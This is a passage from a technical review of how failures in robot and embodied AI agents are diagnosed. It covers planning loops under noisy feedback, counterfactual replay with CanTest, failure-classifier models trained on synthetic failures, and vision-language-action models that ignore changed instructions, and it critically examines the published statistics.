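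GPT-4o did best at 40% noise, which is odd for an agent that learns from feedback. At 50%, a single report would contain no information about what happened. At 40%, if both outcomes are equally likely, it contains about 3% as much information as a truthful one (1 − H(0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event). GPT-4o therefore can't have been making good use of the truthful reports. Zenkri and Brock did not include a comparison with joints picked at random, which would show whether the noise had simply made the model search at random.

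### How noise can hide a planning error

Zenkri and Brock suggest that accurate reports can leave the model stuck in loops. When a joint is blocked, the truthful report is that nothing has changed. The model then gets almost the same input as before and tends to make the same choice again. A false report that the joint has moved changes the input and may lead the model to try something else.

A trial contained a loop if the same sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice. With truthful reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. The share was about 26% lower at a 40% flip probability, then rose again with more noise. The correlation between loops and success was −0.69.

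Repeating a failed move after a truthful report is a planning error, since the robot's record was correct. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied similar behaviour in a 5 × 5 grid world without images. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell into a back-and-forth loop in 81% of runs. The researchers trained a simple linear readout to identify the best move from the models' internal activations. Across three models, in 34 to 58% of the situations evaluated, the readout found the best move while the model chose a worse one. The models therefore had the information needed for a better choice, although a readout can't show that they had already worked out the answer.

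If perception errors can break such loops, the result of an oracle swap becomes ambiguous:

oracle gain = runs that perception errors ruin − runs that perception errors rescue.

Suppose a robot with perfect perception succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and gets stuck in loops in the other 50. With its own perception, it fails in 15 of the runs that would have succeeded but escapes the loop in 20 of the others, so it succeeds in 55. Switching to the perfect-perception oracle then lowers success by 5 runs, even though perception errors caused 15 failures. If those errors had helped it escape in only 15 runs instead of 20, the oracle would make no difference to the success rate, and the robot's perception would appear to cause no failures.

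A gain near zero therefore doesn't rule out serious perception errors, but a large positive gain sets a minimum on the number of runs that failed because of them. FILM's gain of 35 points in new rooms means that perception errors caused at least about 35 of every 100 runs to fail, and more if they also helped some runs succeed.

An experimenter could expose a hidden planning error by first repairing the planner, for instance by forbidding it to retry a blocked joint until another joint has moved. Testing the repaired and unrepaired planners with both truthful and noisy reports would give the same two-by-two design as for depth and segmentation in ALFRED. If noise helped only the unrepaired planner, the loops would be the likely reason.

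### How far the Lockbox evidence goes

The physical trials and the simulation used models of very different ability. Given the true positions, o1 solved 80% of trials and GPT-4o 23%, so GPT-4o had many more failures that noise could turn into successes. Zenkri and Brock present the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of the robot's results.

One of the physical results also fits the mechanism badly. o1 misread outcomes more often with depth images than with plain ones, and both rates were well below the 40% at which noise helped GPT-4o most. If misreadings made o1 faster, the trials with depth images should have been the fastest. But they were mostly slower than the trials with plain images, and Zenkri and Brock leave the reason open.

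The correlation between loops and success comes partly from how they measured loops. A failed trial lasts 20 steps, while a successful one may end after ten, so a sequence has more chances to recur in a failed trial. An agent that picked one of four joints at random would repeat some three-step sequence in roughly three-quarters of 20-step trials, but in fewer than a fifth of ten-step trials. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if loops did no harm. Counting loops only in the first ten steps of each trial would remove most of this effect.

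Direct intervention gives another reason for caution. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested a very small language-model agent that kept repeating failed commands to its software tools. Banning exact repeats cut the share of runs with loops from 29% to 12%, but task success did not change. Another intervention raised success by 17 points without changing repetition. The agent also produced ordinary prose in 18% of the steps that called for a command, so it had other problems that would waste any steps it saved. Still, removing loops doesn't guarantee success, and the link in the Lockbox needs a similar test.

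OpenAI has since replaced both o1 and GPT-4o with much stronger models. Newer agents may loop less, but *DeLoop* (2026) still reports agents that repeat an action and get the same result, even when they keep a summary meant to remind them of what they have tried.

### Covered bolts in RoboQuest

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle that tests more recent models on nearly the same problem. A robot in a simulated kitchen has to open a wooden box, take out an object such as a tangerine, stand it in a tray and press a button. A chain of four to six sliding bolts locks the lid, and some bolts block others. In some runs the robot's cameras show which bolt blocks which, but in others a cover hides this and the robot has to pull the handles to find out. A multimodal model chooses every movement of the arm and base from three camera images, with at most 200 decisions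 per run.

The comparison below uses chains of four and five bolts.

| Model | Success without cover (%) | Success with cover (%) | Average decisions without cover | Average decisions with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4 | 96.4 | 85 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4 | 36.8 | 94 | 176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2 | 60.1 | 106 | 150 |

Liu and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind each rate. Each model played the puzzle 50 times in all, including the runs with six bolts, so the two conditions together had fewer than 50 runs. With samples this small, GPT-6.1 Sol's 12-point loss could easily be chance, but Opus 5.5's 58-point loss almost certainly isn't.

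Without the cover, Opus 5.5 opened the box as reliably as GPT-6 Astra. It could put the bolts in order and handle them well enough when it could see how they interacted, so most of its drop in success with the cover on must come from having to learn this by trial. In its 16 failed runs, across all chain lengths, Liu and colleagues counted 26 unmet requirements, such as a bolt still in place. In 12 of these, the model had pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. This resembles the Lockbox loops, even though the model is from 2026 and received accurate images.

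The 200-decision limit may also have contributed. With the cover, Opus 5.5 used 176 decisions on average, and across the benchmark it often gave up shortly before the limit. With a larger budget, it might have opened more boxes. GPT-6 Astra needed about 35 extra decisions with the cover, but its success rate did not drop.

Hiding information tests a different ability from adding noise. A noisy report puts a false statement into the robot's record, and a good planner has to doubt it or check it. A cover leaves the record true but incomplete. Another photograph might reveal a randomly dropped object, but it won't help here because no view shows which bolts are blocked. The robot has to choose a bolt to pull, notice if it doesn't move, and remember this when choosing the next one. Failing to do so is a planning error, as with the unopened cupboard.

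The effect of hiding something also depends on what is hidden. In four other tasks, Liu and colleagues placed some objects out of view or under covers, and average success for the three models fell from 20% to between 10 and 12%. Failures caused by evidence the robot never uncovered rose by about half, from 0.62 per run to around 0.9, while the number of wrong decisions on evidence it had already seen barely changed. In the puzzle box, 22 of Opus 5.5's 26 unmet requirements came from wrong decisions on evidence it had already seen, usually pulling a bolt again after seeing that it was stuck.

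## Finding the cause of a single failure automatically

Response curves and oracle swaps describe how an agent performs over many runs. A developer looking at one failed run needs to know which error caused the failure, and people who sort such failures by hand may disagree. Researchers have automated this diagnosis in two main ways. One is counterfactual replay, which reruns the episode with one output corrected. The other is to train a model on recordings of failures with known causes, then use it to classify new recordings.

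### How CanTest replays a run

Chen and colleagues present a replay method called CanTest in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a study of navigation agents. A language model writes instructions for 3D scans of indoor spaces, and a simulated agent tries to follow the instructions by moving forward, turning and stopping. A run fails if the agent stops too far from the target or exceeds its step limit. The researchers tested the agents ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego.

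CanTest divides each agent into four capabilities. The fourth, "decision", is the choice of the next movement. Each capability has an oracle that supplies the expected output and a measure of how far the agent's output differs from it.

| Capability | Expected output | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Object labels and boxes from RAM, an image-labelling model | Difference in meaning between the labels, minus the overlap between the boxes |
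| Memory | Labels from the earlier steps of the route | One minus the similarity between these labels and the agent's description of the past |
| Planning | Route from an expert program that has the full map | One minus the similarity between the two routes |
| Decision | Next movement in the agent's own plan | 0 if the agent makes that movement, 1 if it makes another |

A language model rates the similarity in meaning for perception and memory. For planning, the formula is

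planning error at step t = 1 − nDTW(agent's planned route, expert's route from step t onwards).

Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) matches the points of two routes in order and turns the distances between matched points into a score, which is 1 if the routes are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

Most perception errors here are grounding errors, and so are memory errors that leave a false record. For example, one agent walked from a bedroom to another bedroom, lost the record of the first, and left again. Decision errors are the closest to control errors, but in these the agent departs from a plan rather than slipping physically, because the simulator carries out whatever movement the agent chooses.

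To find the cause of a failed run, CanTest takes five steps:

1. It compares the agent's outputs with the oracles' and lists every error with its time step.
2. It takes one error, leaves everything before it unchanged, and replaces the wrong output with the oracle's.
3. It lets the agent continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the error counts as "failure-inducing".
4. It does the same for every other error on the list.
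5. It charges the failure to the earliest failure-inducing error.

This is an earliest-error rule with a causal test in front of it, which Min and colleagues' rule for FILM lacked.

### An invented run with two errors

Suppose the instruction is "walk down the hall, turn left after the piano and stop at the desk in the study". At step 3, the agent labels an armchair as a sofa. At step 6, the piano is in full view, but the agent doesn't detect it, so it walks past the study door. It then plans to try the last door on the left, which also leads into the study. At step 15, it reaches that door but turns right, into a bedroom, and runs out of steps there.

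| Step | Error | Capability | Result if CanTest corrects only this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Armchair labelled as a sofa | Perception | Still fails |
| 6 | Piano not detected | Perception | Succeeds through the first door |
| 15 | Right turn where the plan had a left turn | Decision | Succeeds through the last door |

CanTest rules out the armchair error and attributes the failure to perception at step 6. But the missed piano and the wrong turn caused the failure only in combination, so preventing either would have saved the run. A developer who sees only the final label would not learn that choosing movements more reliably would have been an equally good repair. Reporting every failure-inducing error would solve this. It would also help with ties, because the published formula compares only time steps and has no rule for two failure-inducing errors at the same step.

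### What the repair rates measure

To check the oracles, Chen and colleagues took the failures attributed to each capability, replaced that capability's output with the oracle's, and counted how many runs then succeeded.

| Agent | Perception (%) | Memory (%) | Planning (%) | Decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 84.35 | 81.30 | 87.05 | 95.13 |
| MGDM | 83.53 | 82.35 | 86.41 | 94.90 |
| Mem2Ego | 85.83 | 83.64 | 89.71 | 96.69 |

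They conclude that the oracles are reliable and accurate. However, the paper's appendix defines a failure-inducing error as one whose correction turns the failed run into a success. By that definition, the correction had already rescued every run in the table once, and repeating it should rescue 100% of them. Because the method guarantees high rates, they are weak evidence that it found the right causes.

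It is harder to explain why 3 to 19% of the runs did not recover. According to the paper, errors in perception, memory and planning are more complex and can spread to later decisions. That doesn't fit the appendix, because an error whose effects outlasted its correction would not have counted as failure-inducing.

A more likely explanation is that the agents don't behave the same way on every rerun, so a correction that worked once may not work again. This would also explain why the decision capability has the highest rates. A corrected decision becomes a movement at once, while a corrected label still has to pass through memory, planning and decision, any of which may turn out differently the second time. Alternatively, the repair test may have replaced a capability's output at every step instead of just one, which would introduce the oracle's own mistakes, or the table may include failures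 that no single correction had rescued. The paper describes the test too briefly to show which explanation is right.

If reruns do vary, some corrected replays will succeed by luck. Suppose an agent would complete a failed instruction in 5% of reruns without any correction, and the failed run contains ten harmless errors. CanTest replays the run once for each error, with that error corrected, so the chance that at least one replay succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. CanTest would then label a harmless error as the cause. The remedy is to rerun the episode several times with and without the correction, and to call the error a cause only if the correction clearly raises the success rate. Chen and colleagues don't report any reruns without a correction.

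CanTest's totals also don't show how often each capability fails in ordinary use. The method searches for failures by altering instructions that have already caused trouble, and it gives less weight to capabilities for which it has already found many failures. For Mem2Ego, planning was the most common cause in CanTest's search, with 66.1 of 233.7 failures (the counts are fractional, presumably because they are averages over repeated searches). When the researchers applied the same oracles to randomly generated instructions, planning came third, behind decision and perception, with 16.9 of 70.8 failures.

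### Where replay can blame the wrong part

CanTest checks the agent's perception against the output of another vision model, RAM. If RAM and the agent both miss the piano, the oracle detects no error, and CanTest attributes the failure to something later in the run. If RAM is wrong and the agent is right, the replay puts a false label into a correct record. CanTest writes the instructions using the room and object annotations that come with the scans, and those annotations might have been a better source of labels.

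A deeper problem is that the planning oracle compares the agent's plan with the route of an expert that has the full map, rather than with the best plan given the agent's own record of the environment. Suppose that record shows an open door as shut, and the agent plans a long way round. The plan is sound given the record, so the error is in grounding. But the expert's route goes through the door, so the measured planning error is large. The perception oracle compares only names and boxes, so it may miss a mistake about whether a door is open. Replacing the plan with the expert's route makes the run succeed, and CanTest attributes the failure to planning.

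The expert also has information that no planner could have in an unfamiliar building. An agent that sensibly searches the nearest room first will depart from the expert's direct route to the target. A successful replay then shows that the agent would have arrived with directions from someone who already knew the building, not that a better planner would have found the way. A fairer oracle would plan from the agent's own map, so any remaining difference would be due to planning.

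CanTest may find no cause for other runs. This would happen if the study in the invented run had only one door and the agent's memory wrongly listed the study as already searched from step 2. If CanTest corrected only the memory, the agent would still miss the piano and walk past. If it corrected only the missed piano, the agent would recognise the turn but skip the study as already searched. Either error is enough to ruin the run, so correcting just one doesn't rescue it, and neither counts as failure-inducing.

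Correcting errors in pairs would catch this case, as the two-by-two design did for depth and segmentation in ALFRED. But the number of replays grows quickly, because each pair needs its own replay and a run with 20 errors has 190 pairs.

Replacing one output at one step can also miss a persistent fault. If a detector fails to recognize the piano from any angle, correcting step 6 may not help, because the piano will disappear from the list again at step 7 unless the agent's memory keeps the corrected label. Replay could therefore catch isolated mistakes but miss the repeated ones that do the most damage.

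Replay requires returning the scene to exactly the state it was in before the error. A simulator can do this, but a real kitchen can't be restored exactly after a glass breaks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that moving the method to physical robots will not be simple. They suggest having people check a few important labels or waypoints, or training substitute oracles on real logs.

With these limits, a replay that succeeds reliably supports the claim that this agent would have completed this run if one specified output had come from the oracle instead of the agent. A label from a person or a model doesn't establish that, because nobody has tested the run with that output changed.

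### Training models on failures with known causes

A model that judges recordings doesn't need a simulator after training, so developers can use it on physical robots. But training it takes thousands of examples in which the cause is certain, which developers usually get by deliberately spoiling successful runs.

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025), in *AHA*, trained a model on failures they made by altering demonstrations from RLBench, a simulator for robot arms. Each demonstration consists of keyframes, the main poses that the arm passes through. Their software, FailGen, changes one thing at a time. It leaves the gripper open, releases the object too early, shifts or rotates a keyframe, skips a rotation, puts the keyframes in the wrong order, or moves the keyframes for one object onto another. This produced about 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks. The model, also called AHA, receives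 a grid of images with one row per camera and one column per moment. It outputs whether the step succeeded and, if not, why.

In *RoboFAC*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) took programs that solve 14 simulated tasks and replaced one stage of each program with code for a faulty movement. The arm's motion planner sometimes failed by itself, so some recordings did not match their labels, and people had to discard about a quarter of the data. The researchers also steered a real arm by hand through six tasks to record 480 failures.

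Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, deliberately introduced errors into both plans and movements. They took correct written plans and either had a language model change one object or destination, or used fixed rules to reorder, delete or insert steps. They couldn't alter the movements in existing recordings of real robots, so they changed the instruction instead, or replaced the last image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. Their model, also called Guardian, writes out its reasoning and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on a plan or one of its steps.

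The three sets of categories overlap, but they draw the lines in different places. The table sorts them by the usual definitions.

| Model | Grounding | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | Wrong target object | Wrong order of actions | Gripper left open, slip, wrong position, wrong rotation, missing rotation |
| RoboFAC | Wrong object | Omitted step | Wrong position, wrong orientation, bad grasp, bad timing |
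| Guardian | Wrong object | Wrong order, missing step, contradictory steps | Gripper left open, imprecise grasp or push |

Lu and colleagues class "wrong object" as a task-planning error. Pacaud and colleagues list it under both planning and execution, along with "wrong object state or placement", which could fit any category. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) describe six of AHA's seven categories as control errors and only the wrong target as a mismatch between the instruction and the action. But one of the six covers moving a cube towards a drawer before opening the drawer, which is a planning error, so five are control errors. By either count, AHA's training data covers far more kinds of control error than of misunderstood instruction.

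A more basic limit is that spoiling a run specifies what the arm does wrong, but not why. When FailGen sends the gripper to the green cup instead of the red one, neither a detector nor a planner has made a mistake. A real robot might pick up the green cup because its detector labelled it red, its planner named the wrong cup, or its arm drifted towards a neighbouring object, and the recordings of these failures could look identical.

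A model trained on these recordings can learn to identify the visible fault. Telling grounding, planning and control errors apart requires knowing what the robot believed about the scene, which the images don't show. Guardian partly addresses this by also taking the written plan as input. If the robot takes the green cup instead of the red one, the mistake came before the movement if the plan names the green cup, and later if it names the red one. That narrows the search, but the plan may name the green cup because the planner received a false label, which would be a grounding error.

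### Accuracy on real robots

Pacaud and colleagues compared several models on recordings not used in training. RoboFail contains failures of a real robot arm controlled by a person. UR5-Fail contains steps that a robot attempted without human control, along with correct plans and plans with deliberate errors. RoboVQA contains recordings of a robot and recordings of people. The figures below are the percentages of yes-or-no verdicts that were correct.

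| Model | RoboFail, steps | RoboFail, plans | UR5-Fail, steps | UR5-Fail, plans | RoboVQA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 86 | 70 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 80 | 67 | 77 | 85 | 79 |
| AHA (its developers' figure) | 64 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| I-FailSense | 43 | 67 | 47 | 46 | 53 |
| RoboFAC | 25 | 5 | 54 | 2 | 52 |

Guardian matches or leads the other models in every comparison, but some of the leads are small. RoboFail has only 30 plans, so 70% against 67% is a difference of one plan. Guardian and GPT-4o tie at 77% on UR5-Fail's steps, which are the only failures in the table known to come from a robot acting by itself. Guardian's 89% is for plans that the researchers had corrupted with the same method used for its training data.

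RoboFAC's lowest scores are too far below chance to be explained by poor judgement. UR5-Fail has equal numbers of good and bad examples, so guessing would score about 50%, and a model that scores 2% would score 98% if its answers were reversed. RoboFAC may have misread the question or answered in a form that the scoring rejected. Pacaud and colleagues instead point to its training, which used only simulated failures. Their experiments do support the general worry about relying on simulation. Before special training, the model underlying Guardian scored 73% on UR5-Fail and 75% on RoboVQA. Training on simulated failures alone changed these scores to 72% and 66%, while training on both simulated and real recordings raised them to 83% and 85%.

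Even 77% accuracy is low for finding the faulty step in a longer task. If each verdict is correct 77% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all five verdicts will be correct in only 27% of five-step runs (0.77⁵).

Duan and colleagues report that AHA gave the correct verdict in 64.3% of RoboFail cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4o with five worked examples. These percentages don't measure how often a model names the right cause. AHA's explanations are scored separately, by how closely they resemble a reference answer, and that score can't be converted into a share of correct diagnoses. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that the explanations stay close to the failures in the training data, so a failure outside the seven categories may get the nearest familiar explanation.

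Lu and colleagues test diagnosis more directly, with questions about the type of error and the stage where it happened. Their benchmark also includes questions about the task and how to correct the failure, and a language model grades some of the answers. Across the whole benchmark, RoboFAC averaged 79.1 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 57.4. On the real-robot recordings alone, their scores were much closer, at 68.9 and 65.9.

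RoboFAC then tried its model's advice on a real arm, which comes closer to a causal test. A VLA model attempted four tasks and was paused at a set time. The RoboFAC model was given the video so far and generated a suggested movement, which was added to the VLA model's instruction before it continued. Counting up to five attempts per trial, success rose from 38 of 80 trials (47.5%) without advice to 49 of 80 (61.25%) with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from just below zero to about 29 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Advice can also work without a correct diagnosis. For example, moving the gripper to the left helps whether the offset came from a depth error or an inaccurate arm.

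### Mismatched instructions and missed failures

A robot that smoothly performs the wrong task is harder to detect than one that drops things, because each image looks normal and the mistake is visible only in comparison with the instruction. To build a test for this, Grislain and colleagues paired half of a set of successful recordings with an instruction for a similar task, such as lifting the blue block when the arm had lifted the red one. Their model, I-FailSense, was about 90% accurate on simulated recordings.

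On real recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, the model's accuracy was 56% with one camera and 62% with two, compared with 50% for guessing. The published precision and recall for two cameras imply that the model wrongly rejected 94 of 138 correct runs. After the researchers retrained its final layers on DROID, accuracy rose to 74%. It then rejected 42 of the 138 correct runs and accepted 29 of the 138 mismatched ones. A larger general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 75% with no special training.

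I-FailSense also detected 89% of AHA's kind of failures, compared with 70% for AHA itself. Grislain and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to spot mismatches also teaches a model to spot control errors. But the original data wasn't public, so they built their own test set of 400 failures and no successes. A model that rejected every run would score 100% on it. I-FailSense rejected many good runs on DROID, so part of its 89% may come from a tendency to reject runs whether or not they failed.

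Other models have the opposite fault and miss most failures. In *FAER*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted three kinds of event into simulated household tasks: the agent drops an object, fails to grab it, or looks for it in the wrong place. A model must detect from four images or a short video whether anything unexpected happened. Half of the test cases are normal, so a model that always answers "no" gets about 50%. InternVL3-38B scored 51.5% because it detected only 4% of the failures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected 40%. Song and colleagues report the same tendency in nearly all the vision-language models they tested, including GPT-4o. Newer models may detect more failures.

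The model must then identify the type of failure, describe it and suggest a correction. Before each question, it receives the true answers to the earlier ones. This prevents one mistake from lowering all four scores, but the later scores overstate how well the model would do on a working robot. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the right type in 67% of cases, but in use it could not classify the 60% of failures that it did not detect.

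Song and colleagues found that language models given the simulator's written record of the scene did consistently better than models given the images. This resembles the gap between the text and image versions of ALFWorld. A model that explains failures can also make perception errors, and if it uses the same kind of vision network as the robot, it may miss the same objects.

### Dividing the blame between grasp and motion

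Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, use a hybrid approach that gets its training labels from repeated trials. They study robots that choose a grasp and then move the held object. A failure caused by a bad grasp often looks like one caused by bad motion. For instance, if the fingers cover the part of a tool that has to touch the target, every path ends in a collision.

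To separate grasp errors from motion errors, the method keeps the grasp fixed and reruns the rest of the task several times, changing only the random seed or adding small disturbances. As an invented example, suppose 17 of 20 runs from one grasp succeed. The grasp evidently allows the task, so the method attributes the three failures to the motion. If only two of 20 succeed and the object keeps slipping, it attributes the failures to the grasp. Grasps on a plainly unsuitable part of the object form a separate category. The method gives unclear cases a split label or leaves them out of the training data.

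A network then learns to predict these labels from a single run, using the instruction, the image, the grasp and a summary of events such as slips and collisions. It outputs probabilities, such as 0.7 for the grasp and 0.3 for the motion. For a grasp unlike those in training, it also uses the labels of the most similar stored grasps. The probabilities determine which part of the robot learns from the failure, so that the motion policy doesn't train on runs that a bad grasp had already ruined.

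Repeated trials need no oracle, and they measure how often the task succeeds when nobody corrects anything, a comparison that CanTest lacks. But their result applies to a grasp in general, not to a single run. It also depends on the current motion policy. A grasp that leads to 18 failures in 20 today might work with a better policy, and the blame would then shift even though the grasp was the same. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as a way to divide responsibility for the purpose of training, not as separate physical causes.

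The method also has no category for grounding errors, and its "planning" category mostly covers control, because it concerns how the arm moves after the grasp. If the robot firmly grasps the wrong cup, every repeat from that grasp will fail even though the cup never slips. The rules would have to classify the failure as unclear or attribute it to how the robot held the cup.

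## Grounding errors in vision-language-action models

Researchers can't replay a VLA model's failures as CanTest did for navigation agents, because the model usually has no object list or written plan to correct. Developers train the model on recorded demonstrations, each containing camera images, an instruction and the robot's movements, until it outputs similar movements for similar images and instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as mapping concepts to motor commands implicitly, without the intermediate representations that engineers once defined by hand.

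Evaluators can change the instruction or surround the target with similar objects, then watch how the arm's behaviour changes. A few models also produce or accept an intermediate signal, such as written reasoning, that researchers can correct.

### Look-alike objects and containers

In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a small policy called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which learns a single task from demonstrations. In one simulated task, a robot arm moves a randomly placed object to a container that is always in the same spot. In a harder task, the container's position varies too. After 100 demonstrations of each task in uncluttered scenes, the policy succeeded in 98.5% of clean runs on the easier task and 99.7% on the harder one.

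The researchers then added distractors that matched the target object or container in colour, in shape or in neither. On the harder task, three objects of the target's colour reduced successful picks to 39.2% of runs. But after a successful pick, the arm still lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after a lift, it placed the object correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the right shape, the arm picked the object in 97.5% of runs, but correct placement after a lift fell to 33.9%.

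The main problem seems to have been choosing the correct referent. Each kind of distractor caused errors at the stage where the robot had to tell it apart from the target, whereas a general disruption of the learned movements should have affected every stage. The effect of colour also makes it unlikely that the extra objects were simply in the way, since an object of the target's colour is no bigger an obstacle than any other.

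A fix by Chavan and colleagues supports this reading. They pasted pictures of distractors into the training images and left the recorded movements unchanged. With every type of distractor present, success rose from 39.5% to 100% on the easier task and from 14.0% to 64.0% on the harder one. The edited data added no new movements, so the original policy must already have had most of the motor skill it needed.

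A physical robot arm showed the same pattern. The ordinary policy succeeded in 33 of 40 clean runs and in none of 40 runs with distractors. A modified policy, which also received a small picture of the object or container it should currently look for, succeeded in 32 clean runs and 25 runs with distractors.

The stage rates still leave some doubt because, as in HomeRobot, the runs that pass the first stage may be the easier ones. A failed pick also doesn't prove that the gripper went for a distractor, because it might have closed on the empty space between two similar objects. A separate test with cups shows more directly that changing the target picture can change which cup the arm chooses. When the researchers gave the policy a picture of a distractor cup instead of the target, the arm chose the distractor in 35–91% of runs, up from 0–1%.

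ACT, however, takes no language input. Its target is whatever object people moved in the demonstrations, so its mistakes resemble grounding errors but don't involve the meaning of words. Chavan and colleagues therefore added a small test of π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence. They trained it further on 231 demonstrations of a routine for handling medical instruments. At two of the five steps they tested, the correct destination depended on the instrument's condition, with a visible mark representing contamination.

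One version of the model was trained with a visual cue that highlighted the correct destination. It succeeded in all 25 trials with the cue and in 20 of 25 without it. All five failures were among the ten trials where it had to choose a destination.

Five out of ten is what guessing between left and right would give, and the test made guessing likely because the instruction referred to the highlighted destination even when nothing was highlighted. Another version of the model chose correctly all ten times without a cue, but its instruction named the left or right destination. The results show that the rest of the routine could work while the choice of destination failed, but they don't show why it failed. The model may have misread the mark on the instrument, which would be a grounding error, or it may never have learned which destination goes with which mark, which would be closer to a planning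 error. Chavan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't claim that ACT and π0.5 fail for the same internal reason.

### A new instruction in the same scene

Many VLA models are trained and tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In its LIBERO-Object suite, each of the ten scenes has one training task, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". A model can identify the task from the scene alone, so it could score 100% without using the instruction.

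Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, separated the two by changing the object named in the instruction, for instance from the ketchup to the milk next to it. The new target was always visible and within reach, the destination stayed the same, and every object appeared in the training data. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. They also ran π0.5 and GR00T on a physical robot in six scenes.

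| Setting and model | Went for new target (%) | Completed task with it (%) | Went for original target (%) | Completed task with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
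| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Poor movement can't explain these results. When π0.5 attempted the new target in simulation, it completed the task 88% of the time (11.5 / 13.0), compared with 80% for the original target. The real-robot results are less clear, because the figures all fit 120 trials per model, which would mean that π0.5 completed only seven of 13 attempts at the new target.

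Earlier in 2026, *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported the same behavior, using a benchmark called LIBERO-CF. The benchmark adds 50 new tasks to LIBERO's scenes. Some require longer sequences of steps or involve objects that did not appear in the models' LIBERO training. Its "grounding rate" is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. In the suite most similar to the test by Jiang and colleagues, π0.5 had a grounding rate of 11.4%, close to the 13.0% in that test.

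The table compares three models on the original LIBERO tasks, with and without an instruction, and on LIBERO-CF.

| Model | LIBERO success (%) | LIBERO success without instruction (%) | LIBERO-CF grounding rate (%) | LIBERO-CF success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 9.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT had the highest ordinary success rate but was by far the worst at following new instructions. It completed over two-thirds of the original tasks with no instruction at all. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but choosing among these three by ordinary success rate would have meant picking the one that used instructions least.

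Some LIBERO-CF failures occurred after the model had reached the right object. After touching it, π0.5 completed the new task only 43% of the time (13.2 / 30.8), compared with 93% for the original task, which it often carried out instead. Some of the new tasks require movements that the models had not practised in that scene. Jiang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by changing only the target, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify but makes their test a narrower measure of general ability. Contact is also a lenient measure of whether a model chose the right object. On the longer tasks, π0.5 touched the new target in 51.6% of runs and the familiar one in 58.4%, so it must have touched both in at least a tenth of runs.

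Fang and colleagues also removed the familiar object from some scenes and kept the new instructions. Across the three models, the average grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success doubled from 20% to 40%. The familiar object's presence therefore caused many of the failures, but not all of them, since the gripper still missed the right object in more than a third of runs without it.

The models' use of language depends heavily on the scene. All ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite take place in the same scene, so only the instruction shows which one to do. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 10.2% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 10.0%, about what a model would score if it always performed the same task. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 random sentences such as "Please inspect the rusty balloon carefully", it still completed the original task in 64.9% of runs in LIBERO-Object, but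 in only 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal.

Jiang and colleagues used models trained on all the LIBERO suites together. The same network relied on the instruction in one scene and largely ignored it in others, probably because learning to use the instruction did not improve training performance where a scene always came with the same task.

Real-robot tests by Fang and colleagues support this. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and varied the number of demonstrations of alternative tasks. The robot completed 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of four alternatives, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. These gains may partly come from practice with the movements. That is less of a concern in their test with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and require the same grasp. π0.5 still sometimes went for the wrong can.

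### Information that the network encodes but does not use

A model that picks up the ketchup when told to pick up the milk might have lost the word "milk" somewhere in its layers. Jiang and colleagues checked this with linear probes, as Luo and colleagues did in their grid-world study. They trained the probes to identify the named object from the average of the activations for the instruction's words. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both π0.5 and GR00T, before and after the models were trained on the robot tasks.

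This rules out the explanation that the name disappears completely. The result is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests, because the probes read the activations at the positions of the instruction's words. Finding "milk" where the input contained "milk" doesn't show that the word reached the part of the network that generates movement, or that the network had connected it with the carton on the table. The samples were also small, with 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 on the real robot.

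The researchers then looked for effects on the movements themselves. They took one successful run per model, replayed its images with different instructions, and decoded a provisional movement from each layer. They measured how far this differed from the movement under the original instruction:

difference = average of (movement value with new instruction − movement value with original instruction)².

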